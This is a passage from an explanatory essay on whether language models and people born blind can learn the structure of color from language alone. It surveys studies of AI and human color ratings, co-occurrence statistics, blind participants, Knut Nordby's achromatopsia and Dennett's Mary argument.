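GPT-4 also did well compared with methods that use images. For fruits and vegetables, its average correlation with people was 0.80, compared with 0.71 for a neural network trained to colorize grayscale images. But GPT-4 may have learned from images too, so this doesn't show that text alone is enough. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to connect color codes with objects from web pages even without images, because the code that draws a picture or colors a page often contains hex codes near text about the same subject.

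In an expanded version of the study, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) chose colors for charts based on GPT-4's association ratings and asked people what each color stood for. People could interpret these charts, in some cases better than charts based on human ratings. GPT-4's associations were therefore accurate enough to be useful, even though they differed from people's.

### Ratings of sensory experience

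Psychologists also ask people how strongly they experience something through each sense. These ratings of perceptual strength cover far more words than the color studies, but they are less specific. A high visual rating for "banana" means people experience bananas largely by sight, but it doesn't indicate what color bananas are.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,400 words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. The researchers had to change the question from how "you" experience something to how "human beings" do, because the models kept answering that they had no body.

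The models matched people best on qualities such as how pleasant or exciting something is, less well on the senses, and worst on actions such as using the hands or feet. For each of these, the researchers also tested whether each model matched individual people less closely than people matched one another. For GPT-4, they found no good evidence of a difference on four of the six senses. The other three models matched people less closely on all six.

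Xu and colleagues conclude that learning from images may help. The more closely a quality was related to vision, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5, and this relationship accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in improvement. It accounted for only 26 percent in the comparison of Gemini with PaLM. They describe this analysis as a pilot and acknowledge that the effect of images is hard to isolate. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, did about as well as GPT-4. If DeepSeek-V3 learned only from text, this would be evidence against the idea that GPT-4 needed images.

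Another study provides more reason for doubt. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, tested four OpenAI models on 3,611 words. These are the correlations with people's ratings of visual strength:

| | Accepts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | text and images | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | text, images, audio and video | 0.44 |
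| GPT-3.5 | text | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | text, images, audio and video | 0.33 |
| Two groups of people | | 0.70 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as two groups of people agreed with each other. But GPT-4o did much worse despite accepting more kinds of input, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse than the text-only GPT-3.5. Experience with images is not enough to produce humanlike ratings, even of vision.

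GPT-3.5's low scores don't necessarily mean that text lacks the information either. Its average rating for touch was 3.97 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for people, so it rated almost everything as strongly experienced through touch. It might not have used the scale sensibly. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which further training on some human ratings substantially improved models' ratings of other words. That training might have taught the models how people use the scale, or helped them use information they already had.

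Qiu (2025), however, reports that models can develop humanlike concepts purely by learning to predict language, and that these concepts match human judgments and patterns of brain activity. Such a model might capture how concepts relate overall but still give poor ratings of how strongly people experience each one through individual senses such as sight or touch. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) raise the possibility that language already contains a great deal of sensory information. If so, comparing models with and without images cannot cleanly separate what people learn through their senses from what they learn through words.

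Newer models still differ from people in some ways. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), researchers asked 21 models, including some of the most advanced, to list properties of abstract concepts. The models' answers differed greatly and consistently from people's, which often draw on the senses, emotions and social life. The researchers also found internal features related to these kinds of experience in Google's Gemma models, so a model may represent sensory information that it seldom mentions in open-ended answers.

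## How text comes to carry the shape of color space

Writers seldom say how similar two colors look, yet models trained on their writing learn some of these similarities. The most developed explanation is that models learn them from which words appear near each other. People mention red, orange and yellow together when they describe a fire or autumn leaves, and blue, green and turquoise when they describe the sea. Patterns like these could lead a model to arrange colors roughly as people perceive them, even if no sentence ever compared two colors.

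### Counting neighbors

Raw counts favor common words, so researchers compare how often two words occur near each other with how often they would by chance. Suppose that "red" makes up 1 in 1,000 words of a text and "orange" makes up 1 in 5,000. If the words were in random order, about 1 in 5 million pairs of nearby words would have "red" first and "orange" second. If the real figure is 4 in 5 million, the ratio is 4. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of this ratio:

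PMI = log [P(red, orange) / (P(red) × P(orange))]

Here the PMI is about 1.39. PMI is zero for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and negative for words that occur together less often.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use a close relative of PMI called normalized co-occurrence. For a ratio R, it equals 2(R − 1)/(R + 1), which is 1.2 in the example and always lies between −2 and 2. Simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec learn one vector per word. Multiplying the matching numbers in two words' vectors and adding up the results gives roughly the words' normalized co-occurrence. Short vectors cannot reproduce the full table of these values, so they keep its strongest patterns.

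### Why a cycle of words becomes a circle

In Wikipedia, how often two months appear together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. January and February co-occur about as often as November and December. This is a translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount barely changes how often they co-occur. Karkada and colleagues proved that when words on a cycle have this symmetry, their vectors consist of a circle plus harmonics, which are patterns that go around the cycle two or more times. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, the circle is the largest part.

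For example, suppose there are six hues on the color wheel and normalized co-occurrence, using invented numbers, is 1 for a hue with itself, 0.5 for neighbors, 0.2 for hues two steps apart and 0.1 for opposites. Red's row in the table, going around the wheel from red to purple, is then 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5.

Now give each hue a number, and replace it with a weighted sum of all six numbers, using the hue's row as the weights. Most lists of numbers change shape when we do this. A few special lists, called eigenvectors, keep their shape, and every number is simply multiplied by the same factor, the eigenvalue. These are the eigenvectors for the six hues:

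| Pattern | Red | Orange | Yellow | Green | Blue | Purple | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Once around | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 (twice) |
| Twice around | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 (twice) |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 |

For example, applying red's row to the once-around pattern gives 1 + 0.25 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.25 = 1.2, which is 1.2 times red's original value.

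"Twice" means that a second pattern has the same eigenvalue. For the once-around pattern, this second pattern is 0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87. Plotting the two against each other puts red at (1, 0), orange at (0.5, 0.87), yellow at (−0.5, 0.87) and so on, forming six evenly spaced points on a circle.

Each eigenvalue measures how much its pattern contributes to the vectors. The constant pattern is the same for every hue, so it disappears when we subtract the average vector. The remaining eigenvalues add up to 3.5, and the circle accounts for 2.4, or 69 percent. A plot of the two directions in which the vectors vary most would therefore show a color wheel.

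This result depends on the similarity values as well as the symmetry. Writers also mention opposite colors together, such as red and green at Christmas. If opposites had a value of 0.6 instead of 0.1, the once-around eigenvalue would fall to 0.7 and the twice-around one would rise to 0.9. Red and green would then fall on the same point in the plot. The share of 69 percent also depends on the value for a hue with itself. Raising that value from 1 to 1.5 adds 0.5 to every eigenvalue, so the circle still ranks first, but its share drops to 57 percent.

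Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes for months and years in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's language models. Their proof covers only the word vectors. The result for Gemma is an observation, though one to be expected if full language models also learn these basic statistics.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the proof from cycles to other kinds of symmetry, such as reflections and rotations in three dimensions. In 371 Bach chorales, for instance, the symmetry of the 24 major and minor chords accounts for 82 percent of the variation in their co-occurrence. The theory also correctly predicts that the chords' vectors form the circle of fifths from music theory.

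Their results for stars and constellations suggest that the kind of text can matter more than the amount. In four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 tokens, objects close together in the sky tended to be mentioned together. A Wikipedia sample 130 times as large showed no detectable relationship, because most of the names usually referred to something else. A small amount of descriptive writing might likewise provide much of the structure for color.

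### When the direct evidence is missing

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months depends on sentences that mention two months. They set every entry for a pair of months to zero, the value that chance predicts, and then calculated vectors of 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the vectors came close to reproducing the deleted values. The researchers excluded "May" when they calculated the plot's axes, because it is also a verb.

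The information survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. January and February have similar relationships to all these words, so they get similar vectors even without any direct connection between them. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which aren't seasonal, was not.

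A large vocabulary makes the circle robust to the deletion because the eigenvalues for the seasonal patterns grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion always affects the same 144 entries. The vectors also need to have fairly few dimensions, because vectors with enough dimensions to fit every entry could reproduce the zeros too.

Words such as "ember", "rust" and "sunset" might appear more often near "red" and "orange" than near "blue". A language model could then learn similar vectors for "red" and "orange" even if no sentence contained both.

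However, neither group tested color. Karkada and colleagues studied months, years and US states, while Storan and colleagues studied months, chords and objects in the sky. Karkada and colleagues mention the color wheel as an example of a cycle and suggest that their theory may help explain it, assuming that simple text statistics also produce color structure. Researchers could check this without training a large model. They could count how often hue names co-occur in Wikipedia, test whether the counts depend on distance around the color wheel, and then delete the counts for pairs of hues to see whether the circle still appears.

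### Where color words break the symmetry

Colors will probably fit the theory less well than months do, partly because some color words are far more common than others. PMI corrects for this on average, but counts for rare words are unreliable. If "turquoise" and "lavender" would be expected to appear together only twice by chance, one extra sentence containing both raises the ratio of actual to expected co-occurrences by 0.5.

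Color words also appear together for reasons unrelated to how the colors look, as "red" and "blue" do in text about flags. Historical years show a similar effect. In the Wikipedia vectors, they form a smooth curve except for kinks around the two world wars, which many articles discuss.

Idioms and double meanings are another source of distortion. "Blue" can mean sad, "green" can mean envious, and "orange" is also a fruit. In *English colour terms carry gender and valence biases* (2021), Jonauskaite, Sutton and colleagues found that vectors trained on six billion words of Wikipedia and news text associate "pink" with femininity and with positive words. Such associations could push the vectors for "pink" and "red" apart, even though pink looks like a pale red.

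A language model can use context to partly overcome double meanings. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the word "May" alone, the word stayed out of place on the circle of months at every layer. In the sentence "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded as the model processed the text. This may help explain why the models tested by Abdou and colleagues had more consistent color structure when color terms appeared in sentences.

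Lightness and saturation are a more basic problem, because hue forms a cycle but color space as a whole does not. Lightness has two ends, and turning the color wheel moves red to orange but leaves gray where it is. The theorems of Storan and colleagues require a symmetry that can move any word in a family to the position of any other, and no such symmetry turns gray into vivid red. The theory therefore applies at most to hues of similar lightness and saturation. Even vivid hues differ in lightness, with vivid yellow much lighter than vivid blue. Modell and colleagues found their loop in a set of colors from which they had already removed the dullest and brightest.

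The theory might still be approximately right for colors. The US states are not evenly spaced either, but the strongest patterns in their vectors change gradually across the map, as the theory predicts. If colors behave the same way, their strongest patterns would be broad contrasts, perhaps between light and dark or between warm and cool. Finer distinctions would depend on weaker patterns, which noise can more easily obscure. This would fit the broad but imprecise color neighborhoods in BERT and similar models.

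### Colors in neighboring pixels

Co-occurrence can also reveal color structure in photographs. For *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues took 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most 4 pixels apart, from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They calculated the PMI for each pair of colors, treated a high PMI as a short distance, and used multidimensional scaling to map the colors in three dimensions. The procedure treated the colors as arbitrary labels, so it could not copy the distances between their RGB values.

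The map made from pixels looked roughly like CIELAB, as did maps of 20 color words from RoBERTa and from SimCSE, a version of RoBERTa trained to produce vectors for whole sentences. Pixels probably give this result because neighboring pixels often belong to the same surface and differ only slightly in shade.

Huh and colleagues present this as one case of a much broader idea, that models trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of the world behind the data. For their mathematical argument, they assume a world in which every event has exactly one image and one description, and no two events share either. Two descriptions then co-occur exactly as often as the matching images, so the PMI tables for text and images are identical, and models that learn PMI from either one end up with the same structure.

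Real color words do not meet this condition. "Red" covers many shades, and writers choose which colors to mention, which leads to reporting bias. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only for one-to-one descriptions. They also point out that some sources lack the relevant information altogether. Touch, for example, carries no information about color.

The color experiment also has weaknesses. Huh and colleagues rotated, scaled and, if necessary, flipped each map to fit CIELAB as closely as possible before comparing the maps by eye. Gradual shading might also produce a map that resembles RGB space as much as CIELAB, so the result does not show that pixels contain the spacing of human color perception in particular. Color words also co-occur for different reasons than pixels do. Two colors can be neighbors in a photograph because light falls unevenly on an apple,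 whereas two color words can be neighbors in a text because the writer is listing the colors of a flag. Text and images can give a similar rough layout even if their statistics differ.

Later research has questioned the broader hypothesis. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, reexamined a test that uses images and their captions. For each pair, an image model finds the 10 most similar images, a language model finds the 10 most similar captions, and the test measures how many of them match. The score fell from 0.135 out of 1 with 1,024 pairs to choose from to 0.008 with 15 million. When there are few alternatives, both models may pick the same item because nothing closer is available. Agreement between two image models or two language models stayed stable as the collection grew.

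Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They did not test the color experiment, but it has much the same limitation because its 20 words are a very sparse sample of color space.

Researchers disagree about whether better models or data will close the gap. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) argues that the mismatch is inherent in the data and should persist in larger models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that language models keep aligning better with image models as they become more capable, provided that the captions are clean and informative. Even then, they align far less than models of the same type do with each other. For color, this evidence supports a rough layout shared by language and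 image models, but gives little reason to expect them to agree on fine shades.

### Indirect traces and explicit statements

Text can convey color structure in two ways. Sighted people leave indirect traces of it when they write about other things, such as fires, fruit and weather. Text also describes color explicitly, in sentences such as "orange is between red and yellow", textbook accounts of CIELAB, and tables that list color names beside their codes.

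Simple word vectors probably depend mostly on the indirect route. A method like fastText learns which words appear near one another, but it cannot do the arithmetic needed to compare two hex codes. Its vectors still matched CIELAB about as well as BERT's did, and color words that appeared more often in explicit statements were not better aligned.

A large language model can use both routes. The explicit one is more precise because a table of several hundred names and codes gives each color an exact position. This may partly explain why GPT-4 did well with hex codes while smaller models' color words aligned only weakly, although those studies differ in many other ways.

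Researchers could test this more directly by removing code tables, paint catalogs, color science and sentences that compare colors from a model's training text. They would need to compare this model with an otherwise identical one trained on text missing the same amount of unrelated material. If both models matched human similarity ratings equally well, indirect traces would be enough to produce that level of alignment. If the first model did worse, the difference would show how much the explicit statements contribute.

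The closest precedent for color is an experiment with word vectors by van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*. They trained vectors on a large collection of fiction and used them to predict people's ratings of how nine colors are associated with pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "cold" and "hot" or "unripe" and "ripe". The predictions were about as good when they retrained the vectors without any sentence that contained both a color word and one of the adjectives.

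Next, they asked 100 students to name things that fit both a color and an adjective, with questions like "What is something that is red and fast?" At least two students agreed on each of 242 words. When the researchers removed every sentence containing any of these words, the predictions became much worse. As with the months, the associations seem to depend on linking words, such as "banana" for yellow and ripe. Some of the decline may come from training on less text, since the comparison did not include vectors trained on fiction shortened at random by the same amount.

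The fiction results also support the indirect route. Novels and stories contain few color tables, but vectors trained on them predicted the ratings better than vectors from a web collection about ten times as large. van Paridon and colleagues suggest that one reason is the many idioms in fiction, such as turning blue with cold. Those idioms would help a model learn that blue is cold, which is the only kind of knowledge the experiment tested, but they might not help it learn that blue looks more like green than like orange.

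A filtered training run that tested color similarity would also need a very thorough filter, because even a short table of color names and codes could be enough for a model to learn the positions of the main colors. If a few such tables remained in the training text, researchers might wrongly credit the resulting structure to indirect traces.

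## People who have never seen color

People born blind learn nearly everything they know about color from other people's language. They can learn about shape through touch, but Hauptman, Keil and colleagues point out in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that color has no counterpart in touch or hearing. What blind people know about color is therefore the best human evidence of how much language can convey.

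Research with blind people does not support the philosopher John Locke's view that language can convey very little about color to them. In his example, a blind person learns that marigolds are yellow but takes "yellow" to be the name of their texture. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind four-year-old named Kelli, who knew that only physical things have colors and that people can detect them only with their eyes. She also knew that milk is white and grass is green. Bedny et al. (2019) found that blind adults know many finer points about vision, distinguishing a peek from a stare by duration and intensity, and a blaze from a glow by brightness.

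### The color wheel in people born blind

Psychologists have tested blind people's knowledge of color structure by naming two colors at a time and asking how similar they are. Marmor did this in 1978 with people who had lost their sight at different ages, and Saysani, Corballis and Corballis repeated it in 2018 with blind and sighted adults. On average, blind people's judgments produced a map that resembled the color wheel. *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 review of research on abstract concepts, concludes that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colors form a circle.

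Shepard and Cooper (1992) also tested color-blind people, both with color names and with the colors themselves. Their judgments came closer to the usual color wheel when they had only the names. They had apparently learned from language about differences they could not see well. In the 93-color experiment, by contrast, color-blind participants rated colors on a screen, which may be one reason their ratings matched those of people with typical vision so poorly.

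Averages hide large differences between blind individuals. In 2021, Saysani and colleagues asked 12 congenitally blind and 20 sighted New Zealanders to rate nine colors on 17 seven-point scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. Van Paridon and Lupyan reanalyzed the ratings in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*. The two groups' average ratings were very similar, and both groups considered red hot and white clean. But the blind participants agreed less with one another than the sighted participants did (0.35 versus 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement).

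The average of people's judgments can form a clear color wheel even if some individuals' judgments have almost no such structure, because random differences tend to cancel out. People who have never seen color can evidently learn the color wheel through language, but some learn it much better than others.

*Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering et al., 2018) found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but the association was weaker.

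Blind people may also know about colors without using that knowledge much. In a 2007 study by Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill, most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025), however, they did not use color to sort these foods into groups. Even those who knew that bananas are yellow gave color less weight than sighted people did.

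### What color things are, and why

Someone might know the color wheel well and still not know that flamingos are pink. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested knowledge of what color things are in 20 congenitally blind and 20 sighted adults. Participants sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by color. For each group, the researchers tabulated how often people put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the tables, as in RSA.

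They also measured how easy each feature is to describe. For this they used the words that sighted people chose for their piles, and calculated roughly how likely two of those words were to match. These are the results:

| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Sighted person with sighted group | Blind person with sighted group | Agreement on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
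| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Color | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Color was the easiest feature to describe, but blind and sighted people agreed about it least. Sighted participants consistently sorted the animals into white, pink, black and gray piles, while the blind participants' piles had no such pattern. The blind participants' agreement with one another was only 0.18, so they did not share a different set of beliefs either.

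Kim and colleagues argue that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. If they mainly remembered descriptions such as "polar bears are white", they should have done best on color, but they didn't. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can conclude that they have feathers, but can infer little about their color. The blind participants' errors fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

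This argument assumes that people often mention colors that are easy to describe. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk about animal colors less than about other features. But Paik and colleagues later counted phrases in books and found that writers mention an object's color least when the color is predictable. Blind people may therefore seldom hear the descriptions that would help them most. Kim and colleagues also could not rule out an explanation based on Locke's view. On this explanation, a blind person who hears "white" has no memory of white to attach to the animal, so the fact is harder to retain.

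In 2021, Kim and colleagues studied what people know about why things have the colors they do. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the three experiments, with 20 congenitally blind and 19 sighted adults. Participants named common colors for 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted participants.

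The groups agreed much more about which things should have the same color. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, but not two books. They made similar judgments about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as a gem used for power and a device for spraying chemicals at home. No participant could have seen these objects or heard about their colors, so both groups must have relied on general beliefs about natural and manufactured things.

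Their explanations were also similar. About a third of each group said that a natural object's color "just is that way", and a similar share described a process such as photosynthesis. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter cited visibility.

Blind and sighted people therefore agreed more about why things have their colors than about which colors they have. But the first task was easier in one respect, because a few general rules, such as "natural things of the same kind look alike", are enough to predict whether two objects will match, while each object's color is a separate fact. These rules are real knowledge about color, but someone could learn them without knowing how any two colors compare, so they are largely separate from color structure.

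### Word statistics or inference

The animal study led to a dispute about how people learn from language. In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (2019), Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan argued that Kim and colleagues had dismissed language too quickly. They showed that similarities between simple word vectors correlated significantly with people's sorting of animals by shape, texture and color. The vectors contained much less information about color than about shape, as did the blind participants' judgments. The vectors also contained information about which animals are related, so even people who infer an animal's appearance from its kind might have learned the kinds from word statistics.

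In *Reply to Lewis et al*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) wrote that they had never denied the importance of language. They argued that people reason from what they hear. On every feature, blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than either group agreed with the vectors. The vectors also led to mistakes that no participant made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish.

Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, suggested instead that blind people may memorize what they hear about animal colors, but that much of it is misleading. In film and television subtitles, "elephant" appears more often with "white", "pink" and "blue" than with "gray". Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Reply to Ostarek et al*, agreed that these statistics are a poor guide to animal colors, but pointed out that blind people name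 the correct color more often than an incorrect one, presumably because they can tell that a phrase like "Red Lion Hotel" doesn't describe the color of lions.

The case for word statistics is stronger for associations such as "blue is cold". Van Paridon and Lupyan found that word vectors trained on fiction predicted the color ratings of sighted people, with a standardized effect of 0.40, and of blind people, with an effect of 0.33. Earlier work by van Paridon and colleagues had traced such predictions to linking words, such as "banana" for yellow and ripe, but removing these words also shortened the text, which might itself have weakened the predictions. The later paper largely resolves this concern, because removing the linking words cut 31 percent of the text but hurt the predictions more than another filter that cut 80 percent.

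van Paridon and Lupyan also tracked how each training sentence changed the vectors. Among the 1,000 sentences that did most to move "blue" toward its final place between "hot" and "cold", every one contained at least one of these three words, but only a few contained more than one. The vectors had learned that blue is cold mostly from sentences about blue things and sentences about cold things.

Both accounts are probably right about different kinds of knowledge. Inference from kind explains how a blind person knows that ostriches have feathers, and associations between words can explain how the same person knows that blue is cold. Knowledge of the color wheel seems closer to the second case, because nothing about the category "color" implies that orange is between red and yellow. People who have never seen color must learn this from associations or from being told. No experiment has yet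 separated these two ways of learning in blind people.

The dispute is also harder to apply to current language models, because the vectors in these studies came from much simpler methods. In 2025, Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 congenitally blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colors each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colors would help only one object in each pair serve its purpose.

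Sighted people, blind people and GPT-4 all gave higher estimates for the objects that benefit from being colorful. On average, a sighted person's estimates correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.59 for a blind person's. GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.50 on average with those of both blind and sighted individuals.

The researchers then compared differences within pairs, such as how many more colors a fairy tale book has than a manual. GPT-4's differences correlated with those of blind people (0.60), but their correlation with those of sighted people (0.23) was not statistically significant. This might mean that blind people and GPT-4 share a source of information that sighted people rely on less, though 30 pairs are too few to be confident.

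Hauptman and colleagues describe GPT-4 as trained exclusively on text, which OpenAI has not confirmed. They leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about why objects are colorful or draws on memorized text. Its explanations do little to settle this, because it justified one answer by referring to manuals it had "seen". Newly invented objects, like those Kim and colleagues created for their imaginary island, would be a better test, because they would not appear in a model's training text.

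### Color metaphors

In *Statistical or Embodied?*, Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-3.5 gave consistent colors for abstract and made-up words, but these differed from people's. According to the Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*, the study compared the model with color-seeing adults, color-blind adults and painters who regularly work with pigments. The participants chose colors for words and interpreted familiar and unfamiliar color metaphors.

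The model had more trouble than people with unfamiliar metaphors, such as "the meeting made him burgundy", and with questions that reversed an association, such as what the opposite of green would be. USC Chan, co-author Lisa Aziz-Zadeh's division at the University of Southern California, also reports that the model's explanations referred to bodily experience less often than people's did. Painters were more likely than the other groups to draw on such experience to understand unfamiliar metaphors. Aziz-Zadeh concludes that people, unlike language models, rely on hands-on experience as well as statistical learning.

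The evidence for this conclusion is suggestive at best. Painters read and talk about pigments as well as handle them, so their greater knowledge of burgundy may come partly from language. GPT-3.5 was also several generations old by 2026, and its failures on reversed associations could reflect generally weak reasoning.

Stanford interprets the similarity between color-blind and color-seeing people as a sign that even limited experience of color is key to its meaning. Most color-blind people can still see blue, yellow and differences in lightness, but the similarity could also come from a lifetime of talking with people who see the full range of colors. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* (2021) offers some evidence for this second explanation, because the severity of color-blind men's condition did not significantly predict which emotions they associated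 with colors.

People born blind would be a better comparison, because they share the language but have no experience of color. The metaphor study did not include them. In the adjective ratings, their associations were on average close to those of sighted people.

### Why the findings do not transfer directly to models

The research with blind people shows that a person can learn the rough layout of the color wheel and many associations of color words without ever seeing color. It does not show that text alone is enough, because blind people also draw on other experience to understand what they hear.

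People born blind have felt heat, cold and weight. When they learn that red is hot, they link the word "red" to the feeling of a stove or a bath, while a text-only model can link it only to other words. They have also heard musical notes and felt temperatures that differ by degrees, which may help them understand what it means for orange to be between red and yellow.

Blind people also learn about color through conversation. A blind child can ask what color the dog is, and a friend may tell a blind adult that their shirt clashes with their trousers. These exchanges concern particular objects that both people can identify, and correct mistakes. A model learning from an archive of text cannot ask about anything in it.

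Models process far more text than a person could hear or read in a lifetime, and they retain more of its arbitrary facts. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 gives brown as the color of aardvarks and pink as the color of axolotls. GPT-3 named the typical colors of more than 80 percent of single-color objects, while only half of the blind participants in the 2021 study called bananas yellow. Text evidently contains many color facts that blind people have not learned, so what blind people know is not an upper limit on what a model can learn. A model's success also does not show that people could learn the same facts from the amount of language they hear.

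### A vision scientist without color vision

Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist born in 1942, is probably the closest real counterpart to Jackson's Mary. He was born with complete achromatopsia, a rare inherited condition. As far as researchers could determine, his eyes had no working cones, the light-sensitive cells that make color vision possible. In *Vision in a Complete Achromat*, he explains that he saw only what other people would call black, white and gray. Red looked almost black to him, blue and green medium gray, and yellow light gray.

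As a child, Nordby colored the sky yellow or pink and the grass orange until adults corrected him. People amused themselves by asking him to name the colors of scarves and ties, so he memorized the colors of his own clothes and learned rules for other things. Very dark glass, for example, was usually cobalt blue, and slightly lighter glass was usually green. He convinced some people that he could see color.

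He also found physical clues. At about 14, he looked at a tablecloth with a red pattern through a red plastic bowl and saw the pattern turn nearly white. He could make it change from light to dark by moving the bowl back and forth. He realized that a set of colored filters might let him identify any color from the changes in its brightness. Later, he could sometimes read the hidden numbers in printed tests for color blindness by tilting the page, because the inks reflected light differently. Other people with the condition used this trick too, but it failed when the page had a glossy transparent cover. Two colleagues spent a day testing whether he could identify the hue of a light by any means. They countered each of his strategies, and he did no better than chance.

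Nordby studied the physics of color and the physiology of color vision, and knew from art history what colors have meant to people. But he wrote of his scientific knowledge that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours," and he said much the same about what he had learned from art.

Nordby's case supports Jackson's intuition that a person can know a great deal about color without knowing what it is like to see it. But Nordby had only the science of his time, while Mary has all the physical facts. He also never gained color vision, so he could not compare what he had learned from science with the experience of seeing color.

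## Dennett's blue banana and what Mary would have to know

Dennett's reply to Jackson depends on the difference between knowing a great deal about color, as Nordby did, and knowing everything physical about it. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett says most people imagine that if Mary's captors released her, showed her two unlabeled wooden blocks and told her only that one was red and the other blue, she would have no idea which was which. He thinks they have not followed Jackson's instructions, because "all the physical information" is too much to imagine and they picture a woman who merely knows a lot. He compares this to imagining that Mary is very rich in order to work out what would follow if she owned everything.

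### How Mary spots the trick

In Dennett's version, Mary tells her captors how she knew the banana was the wrong color. Before they brought it in, she had written down exactly what physical impression a yellow object and a blue object would each make on her nervous system, so she knew which thoughts each would cause her to have. The banana had the effects of a blue object, and she already knew that bananas are yellow.

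The hard step is to identify these effects "from the inside", without a brain scanner. Dennett suggests starting with a simple case, in which Mary knows of a striking reaction that her brain has only to yellow. If she looks at the banana and doesn't have that reaction, she can conclude that the banana isn't yellow. Anyone who accepts this, he argues, should accept that she can identify her other reactions too, because she knows about all of them, not only the striking ones.

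This last step is open to doubt because people cannot notice most of what happens in their brains. Knowing about a reaction helps Mary only if the reaction has an effect she can detect.

Mary could also use a simpler clue, the banana's lightness. Vivid yellow is much lighter than vivid blue, and she has seen grays all her life, so a vivid blue banana might look too dark to her. To rule this out, her captors would have to choose a blue as light as a banana's usual yellow. Spotting the trick is therefore weak evidence that she knew how blue would look.

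In 1991, Dennett claimed only that the usual ending doesn't prove Mary learns something, not that his own ending proves she learns nothing. He also accepted that she would learn something in any realistic version of the story. In *Sweet Dreams* (2005), he writes that many readers had missed the point, and he makes the stronger claim that Mary has worked out in advance exactly what it will be like for her to see red, yellow and blue. He jokes that her proof for red took 4,765 steps, and that green then took only 300 more.

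The stronger claim needs its own defense, because Mary might recognize blue at first sight and still learn only then how it looks. The philosopher William Lycan told Dennett that what a person knows about experiencing blue is ineffable, or at least very hard to put into words. People say "It's like . . . this", he argued, and no body of impersonal science implies what "this" refers to.

Dennett replied that conveying red in words may be difficult without being impossible. A few words can tell someone who has never seen or touched a triangle what to expect, and a few thousand can convey Paris by moonlight, so he asks why a few million or billion could not do the same for red. Training a language model on even more text than that doesn't test his suggestion, because he had in mind a description of seeing red, studied by someone with a working visual system. Most of a model's training text is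 ordinary writing by people who assume that their readers can see.

### A robot that works out what it would see

To show how Mary might do it, Dennett imagines her as a robot. RoboMary is a Mark 19, a model that normally has color vision, but her makers gave her black-and-white cameras. The rest of her hardware is standard. All Mark 19s store the colors they see in registers, using a shared code for a million shades.

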